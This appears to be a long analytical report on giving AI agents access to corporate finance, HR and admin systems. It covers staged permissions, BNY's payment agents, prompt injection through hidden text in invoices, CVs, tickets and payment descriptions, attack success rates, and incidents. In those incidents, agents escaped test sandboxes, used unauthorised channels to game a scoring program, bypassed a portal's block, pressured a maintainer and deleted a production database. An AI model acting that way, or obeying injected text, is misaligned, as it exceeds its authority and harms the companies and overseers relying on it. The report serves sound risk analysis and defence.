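| Advice to users | Avoid sites that involve financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information | Do not manage financial accounts, or use work accounts that hold sensitive company data |

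Anthropic supported the wider release with evidence that far fewer prompt injection attacks now succeed in its own tests. But it does not mention financial sites in the announcement of general release, so a reader can't tell what evidence justified opening them. On its product page, Anthropic still tells users to avoid banking and anything involving credentials.

Anthropic used to block the extension on financial sites but now lets the user decide whether to allow it. In an accounts department, that user may be a clerk with forty invoices left to process, who has a strong incentive to approve access. Vendor portals, which Anthropic promotes as a use for the extension, may also display bank details without counting as financial sites. A company that wants to restore the original block has to do so in its own administrator settings, and Anthropic recommends that organisations handling sensitive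 data use a restrictive list of approved sites.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the customer responsible for requiring an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It has no equivalent list of rules for how OpenAI's own agents treat financial sites.

OpenAI also gives an example that complicates granting access one action at a time. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may permit payments to that vendor, and the amount may be within the limit, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. When a company extends an agent's access to payments under $500, it has to specify what those payments are for, or the agent will be allowed to make any purchase under that amount.

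### When permissions accumulate

The main objection to staged access is that access tends to expand and never shrink. A team asks for wider permissions because the approval step slows it down, and its manager agrees because nothing has gone wrong. Nobody asks for fewer permissions, because removing one may break a process that people rely on, while leaving it in place does no harm until someone misuses it. After two years, a series of individually approved requests has given the agent permission to do almost anything.

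An agent can also gain access without anyone deciding to grant it. OpenAI warns that a connector that is read-only today may offer a new write action after an update. Approval gates also weaken, because people tend to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably (automation bias). This is a particular problem for staged access, since the good record that justifies giving an agent more access also makes people check its work less carefully.

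The objection is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The procurement agent whose permissions nobody rechecked is hypothetical. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that agents often have more access than they need, but it doesn't establish whether they gained the excess over time or had it from the start.

Supporters of staged access reply that a company can make permissions expire. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. It also recommends an "expansion gate", under which a company must document, before extending an agent's reach, how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. If access ends every quarter by default, the team that wants it has to make the case again. The six agencies also recommend regular audits of changes in agents' privileges. IMDA suggests detecting automation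 bias by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond.

These measures help, but a manager who approves every promotion without reading it can renew every permission the same way. Tying promotion to a control that the company can verify is safer. The drug company MSD, another of the framework's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. It is building a system that enforces policy automatically while agents run, and it will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that system is in place. A company can also keep some tasks off limits even to agents with a good record. Dayos lets agents handle most of its other tickets but excludes them from changes to permissions. It says it will reconsider only once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have improved and been shown to work in real environments.

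## The case for deploying agents now under existing business controls

Companies already let fallible people into their finance and HR systems. A new accounts clerk may be careless or dishonest, so the finance system rejects an invoice that has no purchase order, holds a large payment until a manager approves it, and records who changed what. People who favour deploying agents now argue that the same controls will contain an agent's mistakes, and that those mistakes should be compared with the clerk's. They also argue that a company that bans agents will end up with them anyway, without having learned to run them.

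### Working through the same screens

In *Secure AI will be defined by emulated human behavior*, Gilbert argues for deploying agents now under existing business controls. He is chief information officer of Sutherland Global, which sells outsourcing and automation services, and he offers no data to support his argument.

Older finance systems keep many rules in the screens that staff use. A screen might block staff from saving a supplier without a tax number, or send a change of bank details to a second person. An agent connected directly to the database may bypass those rules. In Gilbert's example, such an agent changes a supplier's bank details and pushes a payment through a fast track, skipping an approval and a segregation-of-duties check. The company can't later prove who approved the change.

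Gilbert would instead have the agent log in under a named identity, read the screens and click through them as an employee does. The system then applies the same validations, permissions and approvals to the agent as to staff, and logs its actions in the same place. The company also avoids the slow, expensive work of building a new interface to an old system. Gilbert accepts that the agent may work more slowly this way.

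The strongest version of this argument holds regardless of how well the model behaves. Suppose the finance system holds every payment above $10,000 until a manager releases it. An $18,400 payment will wait whether the agent misread the invoice, followed instructions in hidden text or accepted a false claim about a new bank account.

Executives at four companies that sell payments or automation software describe a similar arrangement in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, in which people set the limits, software acts within them, and anything outside them goes back to an employee. The company remains answerable for the result.

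### BNY's payment agents

BNY, a New York bank that moves $2.5 trillion a day, has had agents in its payment operations since 2025. It calls them "digital employees", each a group of agents with its own login. By May 2026 it had nearly 140, according to Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, and each had a supervisor who assigned its tasks and reviewed its output.

BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual corrections a day to payment instructions with missing country codes, malformed addresses or garbled routing fields. The team tried scripted bots, but maintaining them in effect gave staff a second job. In spring 2025 the team helped build an agent with one narrow task. The agent reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to determine, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates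 the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

Another agent drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer hasn't settled. It reads the client's email and pulls records from several systems, and a human manager reviews the draft. Because the agent reads outsiders' text and has access to private data, it could not send the reply unsupervised under Meta's Rule of Two.

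The agents' access was limited at first but has grown. In June 2025 they had no broad access to companywide information, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. In July, BNY's chief information officer said they might soon get email and Microsoft Teams, HR Grapevine's *Digital employees* (2025) reported. By October they had email addresses, according to Axios's *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft does not list the permissions attached to each login.

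BNY's results look good, but much of the evidence comes from its suppliers. Microsoft provides the bank with cloud services and AI tools, and OpenAI provides models. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, joined OpenAI's board in the summer of 2026, as he mentioned in Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026).

Microsoft reports that payment validations now take under 30 seconds instead of five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. The fall in open investigations doesn't show that errors became rarer. The number open at any time is the arrival rate times the average time each stays open, so closing them in a fifth of the time would cut the number by 80% even if just as many arrived. Microsoft gives no error rate. It says reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's responses out of habit, although the responses weren't wrong. That may be true, but explaining rejections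 this way could teach reviewers to approve too readily.

BNY's experience only partly supports the argument for relying on existing controls. According to OpenAI (2025), the bank extended its mature legal and compliance processes to cover AI instead of writing new ones. But Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* describes a "trust tax" on banks that use agents in regulated processes, which consists of least-privilege access, continuous monitoring, and a log of every action and its rationale. BNY therefore had to add to the controls it used for people. Many supporters of staged access would also accept the payment agent, because it has a single task and is subject to human review.

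The bank has since run a pilot with Microsoft in which agents on both sides of a US Treasury bill trade negotiated the price within preset limits, according to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*. The system recorded the agents' messages, the control checks and the human decisions. But PYMNTS's research arm found that 47% of finance chiefs would give agents no access for treasury management, the work of handling a company's cash and investments.

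In HR, the benefits consultancy WTW uses agents to send employees' benefits choices to the outside vendors that set up their coverage. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW's Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026) reports that the agents work across 160 vendors and save tens of thousands of staff hours. As at BNY, people still approve the work.

### What human controls assume

Approval limits protect a company partly because people are slow. A clerk who can pay up to $500 without approval would need a hundred payments to steal $50,000, and a colleague might well notice before the last one. An agent that takes 30 seconds per payment could make all hundred in 50 minutes in the middle of the night.

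An agent's speed also puts pressure on reviewers. A person who spends five and a half minutes on each validation finishes about 87 in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes 30 seconds finishes 960, so one reviewer would have to check as much work as eleven people produce. Other controls work at any speed. A system can reject every invoice that lacks a purchase order, and a cap on total daily payments limits the loss however quickly the agent works.

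Segregation of duties relies on two people judging separately. A clerk who wants to divert a payment has to recruit a manager or deceive one. If one agent enters a supplier and another approves it, the finance system records two user accounts and the check passes. But if both agents run on the same model, text that deceives one may also deceive the other. The same problem arises if a human clerk and manager rely on the same AI assistant. The control still works when a person checks the entry independently, for instance by phoning the supplier.

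An audit log deters a clerk, who could lose a job or go to prison, but a company can't count on it to deter an agent. The agent is safer in one respect, because it has no debts and no grudge against its employer. But an outsider who hijacks the agent has a motive, and has less to fear from a log that records only the agent's name.

Deterrence can still work on the people responsible for an agent, which is a good reason to give each agent a named supervisor. The supervisor also needs time to check the agent's work. According to *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026), BNY's head of payment operations oversaw nine digital employees in addition to thousands of people, so she would have to delegate most of the checking.

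The argument from existing controls therefore holds for rules that the system enforces automatically, and for approvals by a person who has the time and information to refuse. It is much weaker for controls that rely on an employee being slow, independent or afraid of getting caught. It fails if the agent works in a clerk's logged-in browser, because the audit log then records the agent's actions as the clerk's.

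### The comparison with human error and fraud

Criminals were sending clerks fake requests to change bank details long before companies had agents. Keeping agents out of the finance system leaves that risk in place, and a rule that excluded anyone who might be fooled would also exclude the clerks. Gilbert's standard is that a company can audit and justify an agent's actions as rigorously as a human colleague's. Forrester, which sells research and advice to companies, says BNY's payment agents find problems that people miss.

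The principle is sound, and it changes the earlier calculation, in which a company could accept an agent only if the monthly chance of losing $400,000 was below 1%. That calculation assumed that the clerks would never cause the same loss. If they already have a 0.5% chance of causing it each month, the company can accept a chance of up to 1.5% from the agent that replaces them, because only the additional risk matters.

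To use this reasoning, a company needs failure rates for both its clerks and the agent. A like-for-like test would give both the same invoices, including the same fraudulent ones, under the same controls, and would count both the errors and the money lost. Microsoft and Forrester report no such test at BNY, and compare the agents with people mainly on speed.

General fraud statistics don't show how often a clerk accepts a false invoice, because they count only the frauds that companies discovered. They also mostly reflect attacks on people, so they include few attacks that use hidden text, which can't fool people.

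An agent and a team of clerks with the same error rate could still pose different risks. Ten clerks tend to make different mistakes, while an agent that misreads one supplier's invoices may misread all of them in the same way, and the total loss could be large before anyone notices. But once staff find the fault, they can search for every affected invoice and correct the agent once, which is easier than retraining ten people.

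### Gartner's critics and the case against waiting

Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* argues that bans don't work and that Gartner, which advised blocking AI browsers, mistook a general problem for a browser problem. An employee who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot leaks it just as an AI browser does, and prompt injection threatens agents wherever they run. Companies can block a particular browser, but Microsoft, Slack and Zoom have built agents into software that employees use all day, and employees who want to automate a task will find another tool. The article recommends securing agents instead and names six companies that sell products to do this.

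Alger (2025), in *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*, quotes two other security leaders who were more sympathetic to Gartner, both of whom work for security vendors. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, saw "good reason to be cautious". He called for hard limits on the sites an AI browser can reach, strict controls on data leaving the company, and scans of anything the browser downloads.

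Randolph Barr of Cequence Security, which sells protection for APIs, worried most about employees who try AI browsers at home and then use the same devices for work. He also warned that attackers can identify these browsers with a few lines of code and target the people using them. He wanted independent audits and a way to disable the browsers' embedded extensions before anyone considers them for sensitive work, and he welcomed advisories like Gartner's. His concern about personal devices gives some support to the claim that banning AI browsers on office computers won't fully keep them out of work, but he treats this as a further danger and doesn't argue for lifting the ban.

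The criticism is stronger against banning a type of browser than against excluding agents from a particular system. A company can't keep every agent off every employee's phone, but it can restrict which accounts and devices may connect to the payment system. Built-in agents are harder to exclude because they may arrive in an update to the finance system itself. The company then has to find the setting that turns them off, if there is one. Some employees will still get around the rules, so exclusion reduces the number of agents in the system but doesn't guarantee that there are none.

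The remaining argument is that a company learns to run agents safely only by running them. Sarthak Pattanaik, BNY's chief data and AI officer, told OpenAI that others might have expected a bank with its responsibilities to "wait and see". Watt Wanapha, BNY's deputy general counsel, said the bank had to adjust its reviews of AI projects as it went along, and that people who don't know how the AI works can't really think about its risks.

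BNY's history supports this argument but doesn't show that a company should begin with payments. Forrester says the bank launched its AI platform, Eliza, in 2023, then trained its staff, and only then put digital employees into core operations. At first, employees could use Eliza to build agents only for themselves. One early tool cut the time lawyers needed to review a vendor contract from four hours to one. The first dedicated payment agent came about two years after the platform. A company following the same path could spend those two years learning to run agents while keeping them out of its payment system.

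## Can hostile text take over an agent?

Hostile text can take over an agent, although attacks on the most resistant models now rarely succeed. In August 2025, 11.2% of Anthropic's test attacks worked on its browser agent with safeguards on, and the company now reports a rate below 0.08%. The two figures come from different tests, and neither measures how the agent would respond to an attack that Anthropic hadn't thought of.

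### One stream of text

Parameterised queries protect a database because the program sends commands and values separately. To change a supplier's account number, the program sends a command with blanks in it, and the database interprets the command before filling in the blanks. If someone types an order to delete every supplier into the account number box, the database treats the text as an account number and does not run it.

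A language model has no such blanks. When a clerk asks an agent to process the day's invoices, the host program joins the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email into one sequence. Any label marking the email as outside material is also text in that sequence. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but doesn't rule it out.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* why "less likely" is a poor basis for security. If a check correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

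Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction in outside text, because agents need some of those instructions. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a software issue. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, as the user would want. Office work is full of such cases. An invoice is a request to pay a certain sum into a certain account, and a support ticket is a request for somebody to do something. An agent that ignored these requests couldn't do this work, so it has to judge whether the sender is entitled to make the request, which it often can't do from the text alone.

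### How outside text gets in

A clerk could read the note about a new bank account on the $18,400 invoice. A post on the Russian accounting site Klerk.ru, *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ* ("An invoice with swapped bank details that only the AI sees"), describes a hypothetical version that a clerk would miss, written in white type on a white background at the bottom of the supplier's email. The hidden message also tells the AI assistant not to inform the accountant.

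In HR, the obvious way to attack an agent is to hide a line of instructions in a CV, as in David C's recruitment example. If the agent can also open other applicants' files and send email, the attacker could use the hidden text to request those files instead of an interview.

A support ticket can carry hostile text to an IT agent. Some companies let any customer open a ticket, and tickets often contain long error logs that nobody reads line by line. The agent that reads the ticket may be able to reset passwords, even if the ticket's author has no permissions.

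Researchers at the University of Washington warn of "memory poisoning", in which an agent stores hostile text and acts on it later. The agent might refuse an instruction when it first reads it on a web page. But agents compress and revise what they store, and the researchers found that some agents mixed up information from different sites. When the agent returns to the instruction, it may have lost the record that a stranger wrote it.

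### Anthropic's figures for its browser agent

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that get an agent to do what the attacker wants. Anthropic has published several of these rates for Claude in Chrome and its predecessor, Claude for Chrome.

| Published | Model | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
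| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Current help page | Opus 4.8 | A combination of known effective techniques | Not given | Under 0.08% |
| General release, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| General release, 2026 | Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

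In the first test, Anthropic ran the agent in its autonomous mode, so the rates apply when nobody approves each action. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a notice from the security team got Claude to delete the user's messages. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the reduced rate of 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

In November, Anthropic switched to an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work. It reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and warned that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The help page gives a figure of under 0.08%, but Anthropic describes the test behind it in a single sentence and doesn't say how many attacks it made or how many tries each attack got.

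According to the announcement of general release, no attack in the original test had succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced the test with one using stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). It then retested Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. The attack success rate was 16.7%, about twelve times the 1.4% reported in the old post. The safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, down from more than four-fifths in the original test.

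Part of the gap may be because Anthropic also turned on the model's extended thinking and changed how it graded the results. Still, anyone who had relied on the 1.4% figure would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do to the same product. The current figure of 0.08% could also be too low.

Newer models resist these attacks better, though. Without safeguards, the success rate of the same stronger attacks fell from 17.6% against Opus 4.5 to 3.8% against Opus 5. When Anthropic added programs that scan incoming text and check each action, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

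The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's rate was also zero across 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of thumb for tests without a failure, the true rate for similar scenarios and the same attackers could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 129, or about 2.3%. The test sets no such limit for different attackers.

A company that upgrades its agent's model can't assume that the new one is harder to fool. According to the blog cozypet, attackers who had 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 9.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the older Opus 4.7.

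Anthropic's attack success rates attract attention partly because it publishes more of them than its rivals. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026, it found that Anthropic reported on four kinds of agent and showed that the rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, for known attacks on its connectors, and Google published no injection benchmark. A buyer choosing between finance agents may therefore have no comparable figures for most of them.

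### Public competitions

Outsiders attacked agents on a much larger scale in a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Indirect attacks, which reach the agent through a third party's text, had an average success rate of 27.1%, against 5.7% for direct attacks, which the user types. For attacks meant to trigger a prohibited action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An accounts agent that reads suppliers' emails is exposed to indirect attacks.

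*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios included finance tools, approval workflows and coding. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply with no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

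Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios behind those rates, and participants broke it in the other 13. A company might have been safer than the 0.5% average suggests if its task resembled one of the 24, but would have been less safe if it resembled one of the 13.

The participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one exchange with the agent. They also turned off extended thinking for most models, which may have made those models easier to fool. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the study with staff of the British and American government institutes for AI security, so it isn't wholly independent of the developers.

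Anthropic has since compared newer models using attacks from a follow-up to this competition. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unintended payment. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison, but outsiders wrote the attacks, and it tested its own models without extra safeguards.

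### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks overstates its strength if its makers built it with that list in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against each of 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

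A company might try two of the defences. One marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. Attacks from a standard set had a success rate as low as 1%. When Nasr and colleagues let a program keep rewriting its attack based on the results, the rate rose above 95% for both defences. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario.

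These results don't mean that 95% of attacks on a finance agent would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and tested each defence alone, whereas Anthropic combines several. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, regardless of the resources needed. The main lesson for a company deciding what an agent may do is that a vendor's claim that 0% of attacks succeed is weak evidence unless someone has tried hard to break that particular product.

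How far an attacker can adapt also depends on what they can observe. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who can query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds from one who perfects a page against a different agent and then reuses it on the defended one. Most fraudsters can't practise on a company's own finance agent, but if it is a standard product, they may be able to buy it and practise on their own copy.

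The University of Washington study, presented in April 2026, examined whether seven browsers with built-in or added agents preserved the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another that is open in the same browser. The team carried out a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas, in which one website stole information from another. It found conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, but didn't demonstrate those attacks.

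The study gives no success rates, so its results can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages, and it predates Opus 5. But it identifies a weakness in the browser that a more resistant model would only partly offset. In an ordinary browser, a hostile page can't read the payroll portal in the next tab, but an agent with access to both can carry information between them. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, and the safest of the seven, Firefox AI Mode, could also do the least. David Kohlbrenner, one of the study's senior authors, advised people not to trust these agents with a browser that holds their credentials.

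*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had compromised AI agents in ten days, with Claude for Chrome among the targets.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once, so even a 0.08% success rate matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.0008. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.9992^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9992^*n*. This is about 8% for 100 attempts and about 55% for 1,000.

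The 55% risk applies to 1,000 attacks, so a company that processes 1,000 honest invoices doesn't face it. A company that receives one hostile email a week has about a 4% chance of a successful attack within a year. An attacker who sends 20 a day would reach 1,000 in 50 days. Anthropic gives 0.08% as a ceiling, so the true figures on its own test would be somewhat lower.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Opus 4.5 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% with 10 and about 99% with 100. The Anthropic system card shows the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time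 with one attempt and 20.0% with 15, compared with about 38% for 15 independent attempts.

Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts because they resemble each other. Imagine 10,000 hostile emails, 8 of which always work on a certain agent while the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.08%. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.08% chance of succeeding, but one who sends 1,000 different emails has a chance of about 57%. The variety of the attacks therefore matters more than their number. David C of the NCSC also expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the log could alert the company.

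Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who finds a text that works will reuse it, and the chance of success is then far above 0.08%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. The attacks that worked against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked against each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time.

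An attacker can therefore test attacks elsewhere first. A fraudster might try 1,000 emails on a private subscription to the same product, then send the one that worked to 200 companies. Each company would see a single attempt, with a high chance of success and no earlier failures to raise an alarm. For those companies, the risk calculated from 0.08% would be far too low.

It would also be too optimistic for a new technique, because a success rate describes the attacks in the test, and nobody can draw a random sample from attacks that don't exist yet. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". That is a fair reading of the evidence. A company can use the rates to choose between models and to estimate how often crude,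 widely copied attacks will get through. It shouldn't use them to decide how much money an agent may move, because a determined attacker has no reason to stick to the attacks in the test.

### Flaws in deployed agents

The clearest case in finance involves bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in bunq's app by Blue41, a company that sells security for AI agents. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the description of the transfer. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and produced a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. The attack required no access to the customer's phone. After this demonstration, Blue41 helped the bank secure the assistant.

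Bunq's assistant serves customers and doesn't run a company's ledger, but the flaw matters for companies too, because a finance agent that matches incoming payments to invoices reads the same description field. Anyone with two cents and the account number can use that field to put text in a bank statement that the finance department might think of as a trusted internal record.

Klerk.ru reports that researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many companies use with their email and files. The user only had to ask Copilot a question for a specially written email to extract data from their messages, files and chats. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May and said that nobody had exploited it.

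For HR platforms, the usual example is still the CV with a hidden line, which David C presented as a hypothetical. For administrative work, the nearest cases are coding agents, which run commands and often hold keys to other systems. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 attacks on agents, including leaks of secrets from the coding agent Devin and data theft through Claude Code, to show which security principles each attack violated. An attack's inclusion means that it worked on the product, but not that criminals have used it.

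None of these cases includes a documented theft of a payment or leak of a personnel file. That is somewhat reassuring, given how many companies already use agents, but it may not last. Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents (*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

Losses could also have occurred without anyone tracing them to an agent. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, thousands of successful attacks left no sign in the agent's reply to the user. If such an attack made an agent change a supplier's account number, the company would learn of it when the supplier complained about an unpaid invoice. It would probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud unless someone checked the original email for white text.

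## What agents do wrong without an attacker

An agent can do harm even when nobody has tried to trick it. If the finance system rejects the $18,400 invoice because no purchase order matches it, an agent that creates a purchase order to get the invoice through has exceeded its authority. An agent that has permission to post the invoice but records it in the wrong month has done permitted work badly. A company can prevent the first failure by withholding permission to create purchase orders, but the second needs a different remedy, because the agent uses the same permission to post an invoice in the right month or the wrong one.

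### Agents that broke out of security tests

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained internet access they weren't supposed to have and exchanged messages through unauthorised channels. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

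The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Each had been assigned to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some searched other companies' systems for answers.

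METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their reasoning logs was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

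One agent wrote in its log that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. This matters for companies that rely on written instructions, because a model can correctly describe the limits on its authority and still exceed them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant those signs were.

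Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, when it had seven models attack simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the actions failed only because people were vigilant.

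Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs were not 10 independent failures. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI recorded none in the 44 runs with the remaining five models.

AISI had also made such behaviour easier by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not telling the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. But agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case.

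These cases are not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### Overreach on ordinary tasks

An agent can exceed its authority even when its task doesn't involve hacking. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicine in what TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes as an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities. When a Medicare portal that publishes aggregate statistics blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and opened files that were not public.

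Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor". According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. But OpenAI didn't discover the breach until 11 August and didn't notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Australia's own systems also missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why.

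The Medicare case is more relevant to a company than the attack on Hugging Face because the task resembles office work. A manager might ask an agent for total salary costs by department, and the HR platform might block the request because the manager has access to only one department's data. The manager would expect the agent to report this.

In August, ABC News reported another Australian case, in which a consumer's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. It cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. An HR agent told to clear a backlog of leave requests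 could do the same by rejecting them all.

The clearest business losses come from coding agents. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one customers use) of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it was working in a separate test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this itself, using an access token meant for something else, and deleted a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds. Rental companies lost reservations, and some had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

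The agent's mistake did so much damage because three ordinary precautions were missing. The token had much broader permissions than its purpose required, the cloud provider's interface deleted the volume without requiring confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data.

Reports disagree about how much PocketOS recovered. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later, while Techzine reports that it could not fully restore the most recent months. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial backup with significant gaps. Most of the detail comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who also published the agent's written "confession" to breaking its safety rules. The confession is poor evidence of the cause, since a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a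 plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and the facts support him.

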